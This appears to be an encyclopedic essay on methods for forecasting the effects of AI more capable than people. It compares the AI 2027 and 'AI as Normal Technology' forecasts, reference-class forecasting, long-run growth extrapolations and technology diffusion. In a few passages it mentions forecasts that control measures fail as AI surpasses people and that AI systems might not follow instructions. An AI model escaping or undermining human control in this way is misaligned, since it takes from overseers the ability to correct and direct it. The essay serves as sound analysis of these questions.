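# Forecasting the consequences of AI systems more capable than their designers

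## What is being forecast and why people disagree about how to do it

Forecasting the consequences of advanced AI means predicting, before such systems exist, what they will be able to do and how that will affect people. Economists, computer scientists, philosophers and professional forecasters use different methods and reach very different conclusions. Much of their dispute is about what would happen to the economy and to human control in the decade after machines came to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.

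Two groups published opposing forecasts of AI's effects in April 2025. The *AI 2027* team, which presented its forecast as a scenario (a concrete story of one possible future), expects AI to transform the world radically within about ten years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict gradual growth like that which followed earlier inventions, and they count even electricity and the internet as "normal". They also think that controlling AI systems will be a large part of the work left for people to do. The *AI 2027* team expects most means of control to fail as the systems become increasingly more capable than people, so that safety depends almost entirely on alignment, the training of AI to act on human values.

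Later that year the two groups wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree more than their titles suggest about what would follow if someone built and deployed, within the decade, a system that could do virtually everything the best humans do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world would then not be normal at all. But they doubt it will happen that way, and expect any such system to come slowly, through feedback from real use. Part of the disagreement about consequences is therefore about how and when such systems will arrive.

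### Capability, deployment and social change

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, distinguishes three events that people often treat as one. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The report synthesizes other people's research, and language models drafted most of its prose under the researchers' direction, so it is more useful for its distinctions than as new evidence.

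The first of the three events is capability, when a system somewhere, probably inside the company that made it, can do the task in question. Deployment comes when firms build that capability into widely used products and workflows. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states become large and measurable.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045." Both may be right. Suppose two people agree that a laboratory will have AGI in 2030. One allows two years for companies to adopt it and two more for the effects to reach the national statistics, and so forecasts measurable effects in 2034. The other recalls that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to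 four decades. Even the low end of that range gives 2050. Their forecasts differ by sixteen years only because they assume different delays. There was a similar gap within a single survey of AI researchers, where the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

The distinction also divides the opening question into an economic part, which concerns social transformation, and a part about human control. The question of control can become urgent much earlier because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. A system that never leaves its developer's servers adds almost nothing to national output but may still be a security problem. Flat productivity figures are therefore decent evidence about the economy so far, but poor evidence about whether humans can keep control.

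Distinguishing the forecasting targets does not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a sharp separation between capability and deployment. They regard human-level general intelligence as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, so in their view no laboratory could have a finished version that it had not yet deployed.

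A forecast of "capability" has to specify whether it means test scores or performance at jobs, because the choice moves dates by decades. In the *Asterisk* essay, both groups thought it possible that AI would outscore human experts on all the leading benchmarks (standard AI tests) by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think those tests are poor measures of real work, and expect that people will beat the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors in the discussion accept that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but think it is much smaller. Their median dates for a system that can do virtually everything people do were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

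### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system is superhuman in a domain if it beats the best humans at one kind of task, regardless of how well it does at others. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades, but they are not superintelligent because they cannot do other cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract.

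*From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws the same line (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) and then sets a higher standard. The system must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and it is compared with the best that a well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve. The paper also describes a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. A task is simpler if the shortest program that describes it is shorter. No general procedure can find that length, so the score works as a definition but can't be run as a test.

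The words "nearly all" are the main source of difficulty, because AI abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to general ability or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent are. *From AGI to ASI* observes that, because of this unevenness, the first machine to match people in general will already be far better than them at many particular things.

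As of December 2026, no system meets the definition. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports fast gains on tasks that matter for AI research. Models are weaker where the work needs judgment than where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

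### Inside and outside views

Most of the disagreement over method is about what kind of evidence to start from. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how other novels sold. A forecast based on the details and causes of the case is now called an inside view. An outside view is based on how similar past cases turned out and ignores most details of the present one. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate.

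Kahneman and Tversky's main finding was that people rely on information about the particular case even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect how similar cases turned out even when they have that information. Scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take despite long experience of missing deadlines. Engineers did the same when they estimated repair times for power stations. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but the error often appears even when underestimating hurts the forecaster.

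Their example was a building, which finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Suppose ten independent things could each cause a delay, each with a probability of 10 percent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the building will probably be late. But the manager who wrote the plan considered each risk, found it small, and thinks it prudent to add 5 percent to the schedule.

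A forecaster taking the outside view instead looks at how late comparable buildings were. If they overran by an average of 30 percent, the estimate rises from twelve months to nearly sixteen, and the forecaster doesn't have to say what will go wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want to throw the manager's knowledge away. They proposed moving the intuitive estimate toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes:

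corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and results. If there is no record of past predictions, they suggested estimating the proportion of the time, p, that the expert could correctly say which of two cases would come out higher. Then 2p − 1 is a rough estimate of ρ. Suppose our manager can pick the later of two projects 70 percent of the time. Then ρ is about 0.4, and the corrected overrun is 30 + 0.4 × (5 − 30), or 20 percent. The building should therefore take a little over fourteen months.

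The same correlation determines how confident the manager can justifiably be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. If ρ is 0.4, the range is 92 percent as wide, so everything the manager knows about this particular building narrows it by 8 percent. Many of the authors' students found this hard to believe.

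The evidence for the bias was already broad in 1977, but the authors said that nobody had systematically evaluated their corrective procedure. They claimed only that distributional information gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions, and did not guarantee accuracy.

### When to trust a base rate

The quality of an outside view depends on its reference class, and every case belongs to many classes. A new book can be grouped with its author's other books, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. Kahneman and Tversky described the choice as a trade-off. The widest class has enough members to show the spread of outcomes, but they may have little in common with the new book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new book's outcome falls outside their range.

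A trustworthy base rate therefore needs many cases with the same sort of causes at work in all of them. If past buildings ran late because of strikes, having many of them does not help forecast delays on a building with no workforce to go on strike. The outcome also has to be stated in advance, in terms anyone can check. "Percent over the planned time" meets this requirement, but "transformed the economy" needs a stated amount and date.

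Restating the outcome can sometimes make a reference class usable when it looks unusable. For example, the development costs of two unrelated products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget are easier to compare. According to Kahneman and Tversky, overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and planners resemble one another across technologies.

Predicting the next day's temperature is a favorable case for forecasting because meteorologists see the same patterns repeatedly and learn within a day whether they were right. If people are 98 percent sure that a range contains the true value, the value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cited, it typically fell outside more than 25 percent of the time. Meteorologists making next-day temperature forecasts were the exception, and their stated odds closely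 matched the results.

### Few precedents, and a subject that may outthink the forecaster

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about superintelligence cannot yet be checked against outcomes, because no one has built such a system. The available precedents are a few large accelerations in economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, and a modest number of technologies on the scale of electricity. These precedents have little in common with one another, and even less with a machine that does cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that historical analogies are of limited value here.

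Both sides can find support in the 1977 paper. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are "essentially unique" and give the expert only singular information; one of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. But they also warned that anything that makes a problem feel unique, including knowing it in detail and being intensely involved in it, encourages people to ignore distributions that do apply. Both conditions hold for AI researchers. Their sense that nothing like this has happened before could reflect knowledge or the planning fallacy, and the paper contains no test for telling which.

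They also anticipated the objection that a method that pulls every estimate toward the average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which in most situations is not worth doing. That seems right for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but it is much less convincing here, where the forecast concerns a single event and a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm. High stakes are still only a reason to prepare for the exceptional outcome, not to consider it more likely.

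The other difficulty is that a superintelligence might search for a way around the forecaster's assumptions, which construction projects and the weather don't do. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop. They argue that the resulting models will be capable enough to make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities will.

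Clinical trials illustrate the disagreement. Because trials take years, a forecaster might assume a fixed delay between the discovery of a drug and its use. Part of that delay is spent waiting to see what the drug does in a human body, and intelligence alone may not shorten the wait. Part comes from rules and procedures, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves ask whether institutions could rework these, or whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. A forecaster who treats the delay as fixed assumes that neither people nor machines will find an acceptable way to shorten it, and has to judge this despite being, by hypothesis, less capable than the AI systems.

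## The view that the history of economic growth points to another acceleration

The world economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger. By rough estimates, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. Tom Davidson gave these figures in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, on whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year before 2100. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30 percent, and if the intervals keep shrinking, that would happen within a few decades.

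Forecasts of 2 or 3 percent growth for the rest of the century assume that the industrial era will continue much as before. A forecaster who made the same kind of assumption in 1700 would have missed the industrial revolution. People who extrapolate from the whole record of economic growth take an outside view, with past accelerations as their reference class. They don't have to say which technology will cause the next acceleration, though they usually suggest AI. They disagree about whether the growth rate has risen in steps or along a smooth curve.

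### Growth in steps

Those who argue that growth has accelerated in steps divide history into growth modes, long periods in which world output doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson took Brad De Long's estimates of world output and substituted newer population figures for prehistory, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He then looked for a few exponential curves that would reproduce the series when combined.

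On this account, a faster way of growing can exist for a long time without speeding up world growth. Farming populations grew exponentially for several thousand years before they became a large enough part of humanity to do so. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The change to farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and the change to industry about 67-fold. Another 250-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about three weeks, and another 67-fold speed-up would cut it to about twelve weeks.

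Hanson's own estimates depend on how the curves combine:

| | Round numbers | Four curves added together | Three interacting curves (Hanson's preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained extra mode | none | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if a past speed-up repeats | 3 to 12 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

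The preferred version gives the shortest doubling times because it allows an old mode of growth and a new one to reinforce each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming, so the economy shifted gradually from one to the other. According to this fit, the shift was still under way in 2000, and the observed doubling time of 15 years was still falling toward the industrial economy's true figure of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by past speed-ups of roughly 150-fold to 240-fold gives a doubling time of one or two weeks for the next mode. One of those speed-ups compares early human output with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson concedes is not obviously the same kind of thing.

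The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent. But one allows a next doubling time of four years and the other gives about two weeks, so the data barely constrain the doubling time, which is the most important number in the forecast.

The forecast of the timing is weaker still. When Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth, the preferred version put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gave 2067 or 2075. He also refitted the models using only data up to 1900. The preferred version then predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, well below the actual 37-fold, because the model put the industrial transition forty years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, which is impressively close, but Hanson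 chose the form of both models already knowing how the century went.

The sample is also small, since human history contains only two of these speed-ups. Suppose a third comes and the same unknown process generates all three, so that every ordering of their sizes is equally likely. The third then has a one-in-three chance of falling between the other two. Even on these assumptions, which favor the method, the next doubling time would probably fall outside the range of three to twelve weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

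### Growth that rises smoothly with size

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tried a model with no steps in it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

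The reason to expect B to be above zero is that everyone can use a new idea at once without using it up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now four. The economy can then reinvest four times as much in the next generation. Each input rises by four units instead of one, from two to six, and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36, which is ninefold growth after fourfold growth in the first generation.

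Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BCE, when some 4 million people lived on the equivalent of about $400 a year each. World output was then $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions make growth uneven, and each shock alters the growth that follows, so Roodman added random shocks to his model at every moment, using mathematics borrowed from the pricing of stock options. He then chose the parameter values that made the actual history most probable.

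The best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories the model generated.

A finite date follows from simple arithmetic. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about 0.68 times as long. If one doubling takes T years, then that doubling and all the later ones together take

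T × (1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + …) = T / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.1T

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling took 0.68 times as long as the one before, the next would take 13 years and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median date of 2047 is earlier because his fitted curve was already growing faster in 2019 than the real economy. Ignoring random shocks, reaching infinity in 2047 would require the doubling that began in 2019 to take about nine years, or average growth of roughly 8 percent a year. Davidson puts recent growth at around 3 percent.

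The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman ran the model on data that stopped in 2000, the median was 2031, and nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, while growth since about 1960 has been persistently lower than predicted. This run of high values followed by a run of low ones looks more like a step than random noise around a smooth curve.

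### A date that has already passed

One forecast of this kind can now be checked. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot fitted the same equation to two thousand years of human population. They calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Their value of B was about 1, which makes each doubling take half as long as the last. Population was doubling about every 30 years at the time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

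The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He also pointed out that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. The forecast fails even with that margin, because for a date in 2032 population would now have to be doubling in under three years, and it is growing by about 1 percent a year. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster wrote in the paper's discussion that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene.

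How the formula stopped fitting is more instructive than the missed date. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, when the formula predicted only about 1.7 percent. The total therefore ran ahead of the formula, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. Anyone who checked only the total then would have thought the formula was doing well, a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

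A feedback loop had failed. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more output, and more output fed more people. Then, in the demographic transition, richer societies began to have fewer children. One explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median date was 2175.

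Davidson dates the break to about 1880 and argues that it explains why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards. He also thinks AI could restore the loop without requiring people to have more children. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and so more output.

This is the best form of the argument because one mechanism explains the long acceleration, its end and its possible return. But it loses some of the independence that made the outside view attractive, because the forecast now depends on how fully AI can replace human labor, which ancient output figures cannot show. Davidson himself considers the objection that a few necessary tasks that still need people would hold down total output.

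### How much weight the ancient figures can bear

Few societies counted their people before modern times, and even fewer measured their economic output. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas supplies much of the premodern data, acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) looked for the sources of such figures and judged most of the figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE in the economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 population series come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration lasting ten thousand years. In a regression on population figures up to 1700, he could not rule out that growth did not depend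 on population size at all.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for an early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up at some point. But the estimate for the year 1 could be badly wrong. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is quite plausible and no longer suggests an early acceleration.

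Christiano accepted this but thought it removed only one piece of evidence. He argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better data, and too gradually for a few separate exponentials to fit well. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look gradual.

Roodman instead replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in proportion to output (B = 1). Any smaller value above zero still sends output to infinity, only more slowly, and Roodman's own estimate was about 0.5. He had also checked the effect of bad data by raising or lowering the old figures, the oldest by a factor of almost three, and the median year moved only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that errors all in one direction matter little, but it is weaker evidence about the case Christiano described, in which one figure is wrong relative to its neighbors.

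Agreement among the various fits also adds little support, because they share sources. Hanson used De Long's series, which for the farming era relies on the same McEvedy and Jones population figures as Roodman's. Garfinkel's review leaves intact the claim that growth accelerated greatly at least once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Roodman came to think that growth may well rise in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past.

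### Two centuries of steady growth

The most reliable data are evidence against another acceleration. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. In the most thorough expert survey that Davidson could find, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. However, respondents saw only twentieth-century growth rates and were not asked about AI. Davidson would rely more on the recent record for near-term forecasts and give the longer record increasing weight for more distant ones.

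Supporters of extrapolation also reply that economists have never explained steady growth very well. Robert Solow's standard model produces it by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate. Models that try to derive the rate usually produce steady growth only if some quantity has one exact value. If the quantity is slightly higher, growth keeps accelerating, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades. Steady population growth could explain steady progress by supplying more and more researchers, but Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching fall in economic growth per person. Steady growth may therefore be temporary. Davidson notes that it could end in stagnation as easily as in acceleration, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

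*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) suggests that the rate of productivity growth has fallen rather than held steady. Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially, with each year's gain proportional to the level already reached. The paper compares this with a model in which the yearly gain is roughly constant. It measures total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital. If US productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5 percent growth at the start, 1.25 percent once the level had doubled forty years later, and about 1 percent after sixty years.

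The economists ran both models on US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War, and compared their ten-year forecasts with what happened. By the end of the period, the constant-gains model had forecast so much better that even someone who began with a strong belief in exponential growth should have abandoned it. The same was true in most of the 23 countries they studied, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

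This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks smooth acceleration is continuing. A curve with B above zero rises faster than an exponential, and even an exponential rose faster than productivity did. It is a smaller problem for Davidson's version, because nearly all of the data come from after the feedback loop broke, when he would expect no acceleration. The yearly gain in the United States also more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, which neither model predicted. A model with constant gains fits the periods between such jumps well, but it can't be used to predict the next jump.

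The finding fits the idea that new ideas are getting harder to find, since far more researchers now produce gains no bigger than before. Roodman examined whether this would prevent an explosion. In his illustrative model with several inputs, a number φ describes how each advance affects the next, and a negative value means that progress gets harder. US data since 1930 suggest a φ of about −3. The model remains explosive for any φ above −9, provided that reinvested output increases labor as well as capital and technology. Human labor has not grown that way since the demographic transition, but AI labor might. The productivity record is therefore good evidence against an acceleration while people do the research, but weak evidence about what would happen if machines did it.

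### What a correct extrapolation would leave open

Even if the method is right and output begins to double every few months, the forecast covers only the world total, so it can't be used to predict how the gains would be divided. Everyone could share them, or a few owners of machines could take them all, and wages could rise or collapse with the same total output. Roodman also raises the possibility that an AI keeping the accounts a century from now would include the welfare of artificial minds in world output. The total could then soar while people got none of the gains.

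We also can't infer from past growth rates whether AI systems would follow instructions, or whose instructions they would follow. People decided what to grow and build during the earlier accelerations, so the record contains no case in which something else made those decisions.

Even the direction of growth is uncertain. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point, because new ideas take time to spread and the planet's resources are limited. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to the model, the simulated economy took off as before, but then the resources ran out and output fell to zero.

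## The view that AI will spread like earlier general-purpose technologies

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but American factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy but whose benefits depend on other changes. This is also an outside view, but its reference class is past inventions instead of past growth rates. It suggests that the change will take decades.

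In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They offer the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. How quickly organizations change would be better evidence.

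### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion begins when people and firms adopt the products and continues as they adapt their habits, organizations and rules. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with legal research. A new language model is an invention, a better research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work.

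Software companies can release a capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, which makes adoption look faster than it is. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users and roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. In a survey cited in their original essay, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

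*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a response to the essay, objects that a survey of adults leaves out AI that businesses run through their own software, and probably misses the heaviest users. It also argues that smartphones and search engines, which took years to spread, are better comparisons than the personal computer. These objections are fair, and the figures are from 2024 and 2025, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. But the distinction between having access to a tool and reorganizing work around it still holds.

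Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, and argue that AI's use in such areas lags decades behind invention. Complex models are hard to test under all the conditions in which they will be used. One of their examples is a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

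Other delays have little to do with the technology. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, even though everyone involved knows its drawbacks. Better software would not by itself get the agencies, airlines and legislators to agree on a replacement.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters pay too much attention to intelligence. They think power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for society. A system may solve problems that no person can solve and still have no money, legal authority or access to equipment. People can also use AI, so a better system often makes people more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

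They derive two testable predictions from this: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits performance at these tasks and that skilled people are already close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. It adds that someone with less understanding cannot tell how much of the world is really chance.

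In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast only as far as a world in which AI is much more advanced than in 2025 and people still control it. They write that they "do not know" what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They see no need to look further because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI capability. Their argument is therefore about how soon people will have to deal with something like superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually conceived, and it cannot be used to predict what such a system would do.

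Kapoor and colleagues restated the position in November 2026, when they founded a research organization called STABL. They classify opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want AI to fit existing professions and institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and treat each bottleneck as something people might reform.

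Their treatment of AI that improves AI has changed more. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it because they thought a system could not remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. By late 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring progress toward it the first item on their research agenda.

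### What happened when factories electrified

The best-known case of a long delay is electric power, which the economic historian Paul David used in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. As late as 1919, at least half of American factories had not electrified, the economist Chad Syverson noted in Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018).

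Productivity in American manufacturing then surged, growing by 5.1 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David found that it grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s.

The delay came from the way factories used power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine at the same speed through shafts and belts that ran across the building. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. When they first bought electric motors, many used each one to turn a section of the existing shafts. This saved some energy but left the layout unchanged. Some also kept the old engines and belts, so they had more equipment for the same output, which lowered measured productivity.

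The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output firms got from their workers and equipment. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, with machines placed in the order the work required. Part of the factory could stop for repairs while the rest kept running.

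But this meant putting up new buildings, and owners had no reason to scrap old ones that still worked. So the best electric factories appeared first in industries that were expanding anyway, such as tobacco and fabricated metals. Elsewhere, they came as the old buildings wore out.

This history explains how a technology can be widely available for decades and do little for productivity, but it doesn't establish how long the delay usually lasts. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright don't attribute the boom of the 1920s to technology alone, and they compare the United States with Britain to separate the general effects of electrification from those particular to one country. A forecaster who applies the forty-year delay in American factories to AI is also assuming that conditions such as the factories' buildings, their owners' finances and the labor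 market of the time carry over.

Forecasters also risk using the delay to explain away any disappointing result. Syverson was already arguing in 2018, based on work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, that AI's benefits were coming but did not yet show up in the statistics. Productivity can stay flat whether a technology is in the early stages of diffusion or will never have much effect. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to look for reorganization comparable to the new single-story factories.

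### Weak links

Economists have a second reason to expect slow effects, which applies even if firms adopt AI immediately. Some necessary tasks, called weak links, limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free cooking still can't serve more meals than its waiters can carry.

Suppose output Y combines many tasks, where Y₁ is the amount done of the first task, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The standard formula is

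Y = [a₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential. Set every amount to 1 at the start, so that each a is the share of total spending that goes to that task and the shares add up to one. With σ equal to one half, the formula simplifies to

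1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

If one task, with share s, becomes infinitely productive, its term falls to zero and the remaining shares add up to 1 − s. Output therefore rises from 1 to 1/(1 − s).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so making its current tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If AI did the same for tasks making up a hypothetical 60 percent of the economy, it would multiply output by 1/0.4, or 2.5. That one-time gain would be very large, but smaller than one might expect from infinite productivity in most of the economy.

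Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general version, in which output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The result depends heavily on σ:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one-third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| A hypothetical 60% | 1.48 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
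| A hypothetical 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

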